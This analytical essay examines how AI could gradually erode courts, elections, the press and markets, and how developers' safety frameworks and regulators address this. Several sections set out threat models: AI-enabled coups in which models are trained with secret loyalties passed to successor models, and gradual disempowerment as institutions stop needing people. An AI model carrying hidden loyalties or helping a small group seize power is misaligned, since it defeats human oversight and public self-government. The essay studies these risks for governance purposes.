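A candidate who wins an election through manipulation can lose the next one. The damage lasts longer if voters stop believing any result, or if winning office no longer lets politicians change what the government does. Elections would still take place, but people could no longer use them to choose and remove their rulers.

An institution is harmed when it becomes less able to do its work. Courts establish facts and apply the law, even against the government. The press finds out what powerful people would prefer to hide. Markets direct production towards what people want and can pay for, and representative government turns voters' wishes into policy, at least roughly.

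Harm to many individuals is different from harm to an institution. If a fraudster defrauds ten thousand people, and the police catch him and a court makes him repay the money, the victims have suffered but the institutions have worked. If forged recordings become so convincing that judges stop accepting any recording as evidence, nobody loses money or gets hurt on the day the judges change their practice. The harm comes later, to people such as a tenant who can no longer prove that her landlord threatened her on the phone. A severity threshold measured in deaths or dollars would miss most of this harm.

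A newspaper can close without harming the press if other reporters take over its investigations. An institution can also stop working but keep its buildings, staff and ceremonies, as the parliaments of many one-party states do, so outsiders may not notice the harm for years.

Three arguments connect such harm to the largest risks from AI. One ends with society collapsing, another with people gradually losing control of it, and the third with a small group taking control.

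### Small disruptions that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Her argument for the accumulative route has four steps:

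1. Many different AI systems cause disruptions that are serious where they occur but not existential, such as manipulation, security breaches, mass surveillance and unemployment.
2. Economic, political and military systems depend on each other, so these disruptions spread and make each other worse.
3. As the damage builds up, the systems become less able to correct themselves.
4. Past some threshold, a shock that a healthy society would survive causes an irreversible collapse.

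Kasirzadeh illustrates gradual harm with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they are under surveillance. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments cannot coordinate a response because few people trust them or each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

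Most developers' frameworks would cover the cyberattack in this story but not the years of damage that made it so destructive. The omission matters even to a company that cares only about sudden catastrophes, because analysts estimating the harm from a blackout will probably assume that banks, hospitals and emergency services work about as well as they do today. If those services have become much weaker, the estimate will be too low.

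The main difficulty is isolating the causes. If confidence in a country's courts falls over ten years, AI may have contributed, but so may corruption, budget cuts and partisan media. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects, and replies that their complexity is a reason to monitor them. She proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole financial system.

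This reply is partly convincing. A bank regulator can act on rising debt without knowing which borrower will default first, and a government could likewise strengthen its courts before anyone has divided up the blame. But regulators have records of many financial crises, while no society has yet collapsed because of AI. Nobody knows where the threshold in the fourth step lies, or whether there is one. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore describes a possible route to catastrophe without showing how likely it is.

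Past civilisations have also collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years, helped by vaccines that scientists and manufacturers in many countries produced together.

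### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that requires no collapse. Institutions might go on running smoothly, and even become more efficient, while gradually ceasing to serve people. The paper calls a social system "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want, and makes six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
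2. People keep them aligned explicitly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work, people lose influence of both kinds, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Misalignment in one system can spread to others, as when companies use their wealth to shape laws.
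6. If all of these systems drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even to secure their own survival. Kulveit and colleagues regard this permanent loss as an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about implicit influence. Suppose a government collects $600 billion a year in taxes on wages. A general strike that stopped all work for a month would cost it $50 billion, so it has good reason to listen to workers. If AI companies paid nearly all the taxes and their systems kept running, the same strike would cost the government almost nothing. Workers would still have the legal right to strike, but they would have lost most of the power it gave them over the government.

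States also depend on people to enforce their orders. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and they may stop being loyal to a government that treats the population badly enough. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken this restraint. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict and stop protests before they could put any pressure on it.

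The main historical evidence for this argument comes from rentier states, which rely more on income such as oil revenue than on their citizens' taxes. Such governments can often buy the loyalty of the elite and the army while giving everyone else little say. The evidence is suggestive, but Norway is an obvious exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive a change in the source of the state's income. However, Norway still needs its people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a state needs them for almost nothing.

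Institutions may fail to hold each other in check. Kulveit and colleagues warn, for example, that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem elsewhere, because people who had lost their economic power would then depend on the government for their living. The government would gain this leverage over them just as it stopped needing their taxes. People without wages would still need the payments, but higher incomes alone would not restore their influence.

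Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. underestimate resistance. He says their papers consider only feedback that makes the risks worse, and depict a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, that countries may adopt AI at different speeds, and that a trend that looks steady can reverse. He draws on the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but that people decide whether to go through it.

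The history of industrialisation supports this objection. Factory workers formed unions and parties, won the vote and forced governments to limit working hours. But their employers needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. They also discuss resistance. In their view, competition would displace the companies and countries that held back, and companies that profited from automation would use their money to influence voters and politicians who tried to stop it.

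People who object while the economy still depends on their labour therefore have the same leverage as earlier generations, but those who wait until prosperity has masked the change may have little left. Jedlička gives reason to doubt that everyone would wait that long. He doesn't conclude that the transition would be safe, because he thinks the conflicts people start in anticipation of advanced AI could be among the most serious disruptions. Such conflicts might damage courts and elections long before AI could replace most workers.

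### A small group in control

In both of these arguments, the outcome can occur without anyone wanting it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and the result of many actors. By contrast, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a deliberate seizure of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought.

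Every ruler has depended on other people's cooperation. A person who wants to seize a country needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup failed within three days.

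Advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could gain control of such systems. Leaders of a government or company might openly replace staff with AI that is loyal to them personally. Someone involved in training a model might give it a secret loyalty, which it could pass on to later models it helped to build. Or a few people might have sole access to AI with abilities, such as planning, weapons design or hacking, that far exceeded anyone else's. With these systems, a small group could take power without broad support and perhaps keep it indefinitely.

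A coup carried out with AI would be misuse and could happen overnight, but it belongs with the gradual harms because slow changes could make it easier. An army might replace a tenth of its soldiers with autonomous systems each year without ever planning a coup, but after nine years a would-be dictator would need to persuade far fewer people.

An obvious objection is that this assumes far more capable AI than exists today. Someone has to maintain the drones, guard the data centres and govern hostile cities, and a group that could hack a ministry would still not control the country. In the 2025 espionage campaign, a few operators used Claude to do what used to take a larger team, but they were trying only to steal data, and most of their attacks failed.

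Davidson and colleagues assume very capable AI, so this objection rules out such a coup for now but not necessarily within the next decade. A group would also not have to replace everyone with AI. If it needed 500 willing people instead of 50,000, it could choose them much more carefully. When buying military systems, a government would have to decide whom they obey, and testers would have to check a model for secret loyalties before it trained its successors. Both precautions have to be in place before AI develops the dangerous abilities, so it is reasonable to take the argument seriously without expecting a coup soon.

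### Thresholds for automated research

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention harm on this scale in their voluntary frameworks, in the parts about AI that speeds up research.

Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams in certain fields. These are fields where fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now the company tests only for AI research, which it finds easier to assess and which could bring on the other dangers sooner. A model can meet the threshold in either of two ways:

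- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost.
- AI progress doubles, so that one year brings as much as two years would have brought before, and the automation of research plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase.

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that progress has to speed up in absolute terms. If other factors slowed research by half and AI made up the difference, that would not meet the threshold's second test. The test is a poor measure of dependence on AI, because AI could by then be doing much of the work people used to do. Anthropic designed the test to catch the start of rapid self-improvement.

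The safeguards at this level are best suited to the danger of a small group seizing power. Anthropic recommends industry-wide controls on insiders, including chief executives. It also plans to log all critical AI development activities and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. This search might reveal an employee trying to train a secret loyalty into a model, but it would not detect a government lawfully replacing its civil servants with AI. The phrase "global balance of power" also usually refers to power between countries, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with people's power over their own institutions.

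Google DeepMind writes that AI research abilities could reduce "society's overall ability to manage AI risks" and lead to severe harm through misalignment, misuse or "structural risks". It doesn't define the last term, even in its glossary, but it probably means something like the structural harm Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, which can occur without a single culprit or malfunction.

Google DeepMind sets two critical levels for a model's ability to speed up or automate AI research. A model reaches one if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the other if it can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost. The company tests models' research ability and may also use evidence of its own progress, since it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into automating AI research. Neither level requires it to examine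 whether courts, governments or markets are coping.

Google DeepMind's safeguards leave a similar gap. The company describes deployment safeguards as measures against "the misuse or misaligned expression of critical capabilities", and security as protection for the model's weights. It names the risk that a model's spread could weaken public institutions, but it names no safeguard designed for cases where this happens even though the model obeys its users and nobody steals it.

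AI companies have good reason to track the speed of research. Faster research can harm institutions by leaving them too little time to adapt, and research speed is easier for a company to measure than public trust. For example, a legislature might need three years to write an AI law and start enforcing it. If AI progressed twice as fast as lawmakers expected, the law would take effect when models were as advanced as they had expected them to be after six years.

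But research ability is a poor test for slow harm. A model that is mediocre at research might still process benefit claims, draft regulations and answer voters' letters for a hundredth of what a civil servant costs. Thirty governments could replace most of their staff with it over ten years without the model reaching either company's threshold. Another model could cross both thresholds in a laboratory before any court or ministry had changed.

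### Measuring the health of institutions

Detecting the slower harm would require measuring the institutions themselves. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much popular content people still create. For government, they suggest tracking how complex legislation is, what role AI plays in courts, policymaking and security forces, and whether democratic processes still affect outcomes.

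Most of these indicators measure how much an institution uses AI. That is useful, but greater use isn't always harmful. A court that uses AI to translate testimony, for example, may do its work better than before. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful assistance from harmful displacement among their open research questions. Each indicator of use should therefore be paired with a measure of whether the institution still works. The table lists some possible pairs, which combine Kulveit and colleagues' proposals with other possible measures.

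| Institution | AI's role | Whether the institution still works |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Share of legal filings and draft judgments that AI writes | How often fabricated evidence decides a case, and whether governments obey rulings against them |
| Elections | Share of voters who get political information mainly from chatbots | Whether losing candidates accept the results and governments that lose leave office |
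| Press | Share of widely read news that AI writes | Number of original investigations, and how often later evidence confirms them |
| Markets | Share of major business decisions and spending that AI controls | Share of output that goes to households |
| Representative government | AI's part in drafting laws and advising politicians | How often policy changes after public opinion does |

Some measures of gradual harm already exist. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received around 60 percent of American national output for over a century, and that consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70 percent. If AI systems did most of the work and companies increasingly produced for each other's machines, both shares would fall, possibly while the economy grew quickly. Other measures would be much harder to obtain. Courts cannot count the forgeries they fail to notice, and a match between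 policy and public opinion would not show that governments respond to the public, because policy can also shape opinion.

Even good figures would not show what caused a decline. Researchers could compare similar regions that adopted AI at different times to help separate AI's effects from those of a recession or a corrupt government. But they would still find it difficult to attribute the decline to one developer's model when people use several.

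Neither Anthropic's policy nor Google DeepMind's framework includes an indicator of this kind. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover threat models, the abilities and behaviour of its models, safeguards, and any other considerations material to the analysis. They can include data on institutions but are not required to. Outside its policy, Anthropic publishes an Economic Index, which shows what kinds of work people use Claude for and how far they delegate it. The Index provides evidence about AI's role in the economy but does not show whether any institution still works, and none of the policy's thresholds depends on it.

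A developer adding such a threshold would have to choose a level at which to act. Kulveit and colleagues list this as another open question, since nobody yet knows at what point people's influence over an institution becomes too weak to recover.

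## Whether a company's risk management can protect social institutions

Risk management is how an organisation finds dangers, judges how serious they are and decides what to do about them, including the level of harm at which to act. It works best for dangers that a company creates and controls. Trust in elections can fall for many reasons besides AI, and no AI company runs an election, so a developer might be unable to manage that risk even if it tried.

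### The steps of risk management

ISO 31000, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization, describes risk management as a cycle. An organisation identifies its risks, analyses them, evaluates whether they are acceptable, treats those that are not, and monitors the results. A ferry company might identify fog as a risk and analyse how often it occurs and how deadly a collision would be. If the company judged the danger too great, it could install better radar or cancel crossings, then count near misses to see whether the change had worked.

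Google DeepMind divides the work into five steps. Suppose its newest model seemed unusually persuasive:

1. **Risk identification.** Staff look for possible severe risks using internal lists, their own expertise and outside research. They have already chosen harmful manipulation as one of four areas to cover, so they would have scenarios ready.
2. **Inherent risk assessment.** They test what the model could do without safeguards. Just below each critical capability level is an "alert threshold", which warns them that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment.
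3. **Risk mitigation.** If the model crosses the alert threshold, they draw up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If they find that the model is still far from the critical level, they may simply move the alert threshold.
4. **Residual risk assessment.** They test how well the safeguards hold up, for instance by trying to get around them.
5. **Risk acceptance determination.** An internal body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

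The company may revise its assessments after a release if it learns of incidents, but monitoring is not a separate step. This matters for slow harms because new tests normally follow a change in the model. If political campaigns found a damaging new use for an unchanged model, its test scores would stay the same, and the company could learn of the problem only through monitoring.

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. A sinking would harm a ferry company as well as its passengers. But an AI developer might lose nothing if voters stopped believing election results, and could even gain users if they turned from newspapers to chatbots. Its risk managers will protect elections only if the company makes that an objective or the law requires it to.

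### Five conditions and two risks

These steps work only if a company can specify the harm, find an indicator of it, trace a causal link to its own product and apply a safeguard. Someone also has to be accountable for the result. The table applies these conditions to a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon and to models that erode trust in elections.

| Condition | Biological weapon | Trust in elections |
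|---|---|---|
| A harm the company can specify | Deaths from a released pathogen | More people reject honest results |
| An indicator | Tests of how much the model helps a novice | Surveys, and whether losing candidates concede |
| A causal link to the product | A traceable path from the model's answers to the attack | Many other causes, including other developers' models |
| A safeguard within its power | Refusals, filters, account checks, security for the weights | Rules against deceptive campaigns, accurate answers about voting |
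| Someone accountable | The people who approve the release | Nobody for the combined effect |

Trust is hard to specify because less of it is sometimes better. If a government rigs its elections, citizens are right to stop believing the results. An indicator therefore has to compare what voters believe with what independent auditors of the vote found. Pollsters can do this, but only after an election, when the damage may already have happened.

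Suppose the share of voters who accept an honest result falls from 80 to 60 percent over two elections. In the same period, a losing candidate falsely claims fraud, several local newspapers close, and three popular chatbots repeat rumours about the count. Each developer could measure part of its contribution with a randomised trial, comparing people who ask its chatbot about the election with people who do not. But the trial would miss the rumours that users pass on to friends, and it would not measure the effects of the other two chatbots.

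Developers have some useful safeguards. Anthropic's usage rules from November 12, 2026 have a new section on deceptive campaigns, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI* (2026). The section covers hiding who is behind a message, using fake accounts to spread it, and building tools for influence operations. A developer can also make sure its model gives the right polling dates, but it cannot make a losing candidate concede. If its model corrected one party's false claims more often than another's, supporters of the party corrected more often might conclude that the company was working against them, even if every correction was accurate.

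The weapons risk meets the conditions better, though not completely. A developer can refuse to help with a pathogen but cannot inspect the orders of every firm that sells synthetic DNA. For models that could help with novel weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and recommend to policymakers how to detect and respond to them. Still, a developer may be able to prevent an attack just by refusing to help a novice, whereas removing its own influence on an election would leave most causes of distrust in place.

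Accountability is also clearer for weapons risks. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Google DeepMind gives the decision to "the appropriate governance function", without naming an office.

### The collective-action problem

How well a developer's precautions work also depends on what its competitors do. Anthropic gave this as its reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy specified the safeguards that would keep risk acceptable at each level of capability, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not put them in place.

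Anthropic now argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It says that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do, whatever its competitors do, from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that automates research, Anthropic recommends industry-wide security that could protect model weights even from the best-equipped states. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on how to reach that level of security.

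One company's restraint may achieve little. If ten developers each add an independent 1 percent chance of disaster a year, the total annual risk is about 9.6 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If one developer withdraws, the total falls to about 8.6 percent.

The total risk falls by less if rivals take the developer's customers. If each developer's risk grows in proportion to its use, and half of the customers move to the other nine developers, the total is about 9.1 percent. If all of them move, the total returns to about 9.6 percent.

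Withdrawal can even increase the danger. Suppose the developer that leaves was unusually careful and posed a risk of only 0.2 percent, so that the ten together posed a risk of 8.8 percent. If all its customers moved to the nine less careful developers, the total would rise to about 9.6 percent. If instead all ten stayed and each cut its risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the total would fall to about 4.9 percent.

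These figures assume that the risks are independent, which is more plausible for accidents than for misuse. A terrorist who can choose among ten models needs only the one with the weakest safeguards, so if a careful developer left, this risk might not fall. Damage to trust in elections builds up from many small contributions, and each of the ten developers could truthfully report that its own contribution was too small to notice.

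Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, notes that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments, so the old promise was less binding than many people thought.

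The argument has limits. Cutting the yearly chance of a disaster from 9.6 to 8.6 percent would be a great achievement for one company, but most of the risk would remain. And if every developer stays in the field because the others would replace it, the total risk never falls.

The argument also assumes that a careful company does not speed up its rivals by staying in the field. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead accelerates the field. He thinks a leading company can make up for this through a "Race to the Top", in which others copy its good practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. This is his own account, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that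 recruits care about. It would probably do less to protect elections, because engineers seem less likely to choose an employer based on how its chatbots handle voting.

### Marginal risk as a reason to go ahead

Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind allow marginal risk to affect their decisions, so either may go ahead partly because its own model adds little to the danger from others. Anthropic attaches more conditions. Its Risk Reports must still analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. If it finds that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must also:

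- compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors;
- explain how the comparison affected its risk assessment;
- describe any benefits of continuing;
- report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trust is a group of people without a financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors.

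Anthropic has also made two promises that depend on its competitors, both about "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model and clearly leads the field, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will match those safeguards or delay. Neither promise applies when Anthropic has several close rivals and one of them is careless, which is the situation that worries it most. In other cases, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

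Google DeepMind treats marginal risk as an ordinary consideration when assessing misuse and requires no special approval to take it into account. It may also judge its security measures adequate because they match or exceed what others apply to similar models. This comparison also covers models that automate AI research, though Google DeepMind warns that the theft of such a model could have lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI.

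Google DeepMind acknowledges that some of its safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. But if each company takes the others' current practice as its standard, no company has to improve first. For slow harms, companies using marginal analysis could approve every step of a decline. If ten chatbots each repeated slightly more election rumours every year, each developer could defend its chatbot as no worse than the other nine.

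### How outside groups have graded the frameworks

Several groups have graded companies' risk management against their own criteria. The table compares three assessments from 2025: the 65-criteria study of twelve frameworks, an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, and an assessment by SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies AI risk management.

| Assessment | Criteria | Results |
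|---|---|---|
| SaferAI ratings, July 2025 | Risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance | Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 18% |
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025 | 65 criteria based on practice in safety-critical industries | Median of about 18% |
| *AI Safety Index*, winter 2025 | 35 indicators, including conduct as well as written policy | C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, D or lower for the rest |

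A common weakness was that companies stated no numerical limit on the risk they would accept. Aircraft designers, by comparison, aim to keep any failure that would cause a catastrophic crash below about one in a billion flight hours. Without such a limit, a company can carry out every step of ISO 31000 and still decide that whatever risk remains is acceptable.

These scores are for older documents, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since issued new versions. Even high scores would be limited evidence that a company can protect elections, because most of the criteria concern how well it handles the risks it has chosen to cover.

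### Companies as judges of their own risks

Even a company with a perfect score would be judging risks it profits from. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest stock market flotation ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If its staff found a new model too dangerous to release, they would be reporting it when withholding the model would be very expensive for the company.

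*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts how Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed reasons to doubt Anthropic, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on accelerating AI research, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, such as delaying the Mythos model, filtering biology questions very strictly and supporting SB 53. thezvi agrees that these came at substantial cost, though he thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. The decisions are evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety, but they do not establish that it would judge correctly when it had far more to lose.

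Companies answer this criticism with board approval, public reports and outside review. Board approval helps most if the directors have little to gain from a release, which Anthropic's trust is meant to ensure. Google DeepMind describes legal, compliance and safety reviews with ways to escalate a concern, but all of these are internal.

Public reports let outsiders check a company's reasoning, though companies remove sensitive parts first. Anthropic's policy requires outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a highly capable model and redactions prevent readers from meaningfully assessing its conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) is an assessment for METR based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the assessment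 or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

METR took on that review under older terms, before Anthropic announced broader access on October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR can publish without approval, subject to redactions in narrow categories. It may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. METR takes no payment for its work but receives access to models, which it also uses in its research.

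Outside reviewers can add to a company's own risk assessment. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from models in mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on its overall progress and the models it expected to build (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The day before the filing, it had written that its newest released model probably had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Anthropic's duty to obtain outside review without a request from the trust depends on a report covering a model that crosses the threshold, so it is unclear whether that duty now applies.

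METR's review also shows the limits of this arrangement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the company's faster progress would help others speed up too. His reason is serious, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment instead of the company's. METR can publish its disagreement but cannot block a release. Its reviews of misalignment and automated research also do not examine whether Anthropic's models affect elections, which would take political scientists as well as experts on AI models.

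### The Digital Services Act

EU law already requires some companies to manage their effects on elections. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks every year, including "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". The companies must reduce the risks they find, pay an independent auditor to check their compliance, and publish reports. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

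The act requires a platform to examine things it controls, such as its recommendation algorithm, advertising system and moderation rules. It does not specify how much damage to an election is too much, and a platform's duties do not depend on proof that it caused a fall in trust. This avoids two of the problems that make elections hard to fit into an AI developer's framework. The act can also apply to chatbots that work as search engines. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly European users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025.

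The first rounds of risk assessments produced mixed evidence. The first platforms assessed their risks in August 2023, but most of the public reports did not appear until November 2024, five months after the European Parliament election. Civil society groups that read the reports complained that the platforms wrote mainly about what users posted and too little about their own design. The groups also found too little data to tell whether the safeguards worked.

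TikTok had been through more than one yearly risk assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act before Romania's presidential vote, which the country's constitutional court later annulled. These assessments did not prevent the suspected covert campaign there, but the act gave the European Commission powers to respond. In December 2024, the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve election-related data, then opened proceedings on whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the risks. An AI developer's voluntary framework does not give any public authority such powers.

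The act also lets approved researchers request internal data from platforms to study systemic risks. Similar access to chatbot records, with protections for users' privacy, could help researchers compare several developers' effects on the same election. Nobody has shown that the act has made voters trust honest results more, and its effect would be hard to separate from everything else that happens in an election.

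Some critics object that a government could use a law like the EU's Digital Services Act to control political debate. In 2025, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee called the act a foreign censorship threat. The act does not define which political opinions are harmful, but officials could still press companies to remove lawful criticism. This risk is a reason to limit such laws to deceptive methods and product design, and to let courts review regulators' demands.

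### Bank supervision

Before 2008, bank supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was sound on its own, so they could miss dangers that arise when many banks do the same thing at once. After the crisis, governments set up new bodies to watch the whole system, including the European Systemic Risk Board and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. The Committee can require banks to build up extra capital in good times and let them use it in bad times, as it did when the pandemic began in March 2020.

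Such bodies can find problems that no firm sees by itself. In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England asked about fifty banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to the same market shock. Comparing the answers showed that some funds expected to borrow more from their banks, but the banks did not plan to lend them the money.

A public authority could run a similar exercise for AI developers. It might ask ten of them what their monitoring would detect if an influence operation split its work among all their chatbots in the week before an election. One company might see only harmless translations, another a batch of short biographies, and a third questions about local politics. The authority could then work out what information the companies would need to share to recognise the operation.

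Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks. This comparison covers supervision of a single firm but not of the whole system. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also objects, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory. He says large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades.

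Bank examiners also have a regulator's legal powers behind them, though even those can be insufficient. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Its supervisors had seen many of the problems but did not force the bank to fix them in time.

The comparison with banking also fails in other ways. A regulator can require a bank to hold extra capital, but nobody has found a similar reserve for trust in elections. Regulators also license the banks they supervise, whereas an election depends on parties, journalists and voters, whom a democratic government should not supervise in the same way. A body that watched over elections would therefore need much narrower powers than a bank regulator. It could publish independent measurements and investigate AI companies'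 conduct, but should have no power over what citizens or newspapers say.

### What a company can do and what needs others

A developer can still do a lot alone. Anthropic publishes safety goals and reports whether it has met them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months early. A developer could set similar goals for elections, such as a minimum accuracy for answers about voting in every language its users speak.

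A company can also slow down on its own. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and safeguards. Such a delay gives the company time to prepare, but gives courts and election officials little extra time if competitors continue at full speed.

| Task | What a developer can do alone | What needs others |
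|---|---|---|
| Stop influence operations | Close the accounts it detects | Companies sharing data to trace an operation across several services |
| Measure effects on trust | Run trials of its own model | Researchers or a public body surveying the whole electorate |
| Check its own judgment | Publish reports and invite reviewers | A regulator able to demand evidence and block a release |
| Slow the pace of change | Delay its own models | A law or agreement that binds competitors |
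| Repair a damaged election | Correct its model and preserve records | Election officials and courts able to recount or rerun the vote |

Companies could arrange some of this among themselves, such as sharing data on influence operations. Companies in many industries already exchange information about cyberattacks. But those with the weakest safeguards have the least reason to join, and investigators may need records that a company would prefer to keep private. Regulators can compel companies to take part and to hand over such records.

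Amodei's proposal for federal legislation would do some of what companies cannot do alone. It calls for mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable. All five principles concern developers and their models. Slower development would give elections and courts more time to adapt, but a government would still need to make someone responsible for checking whether they had.
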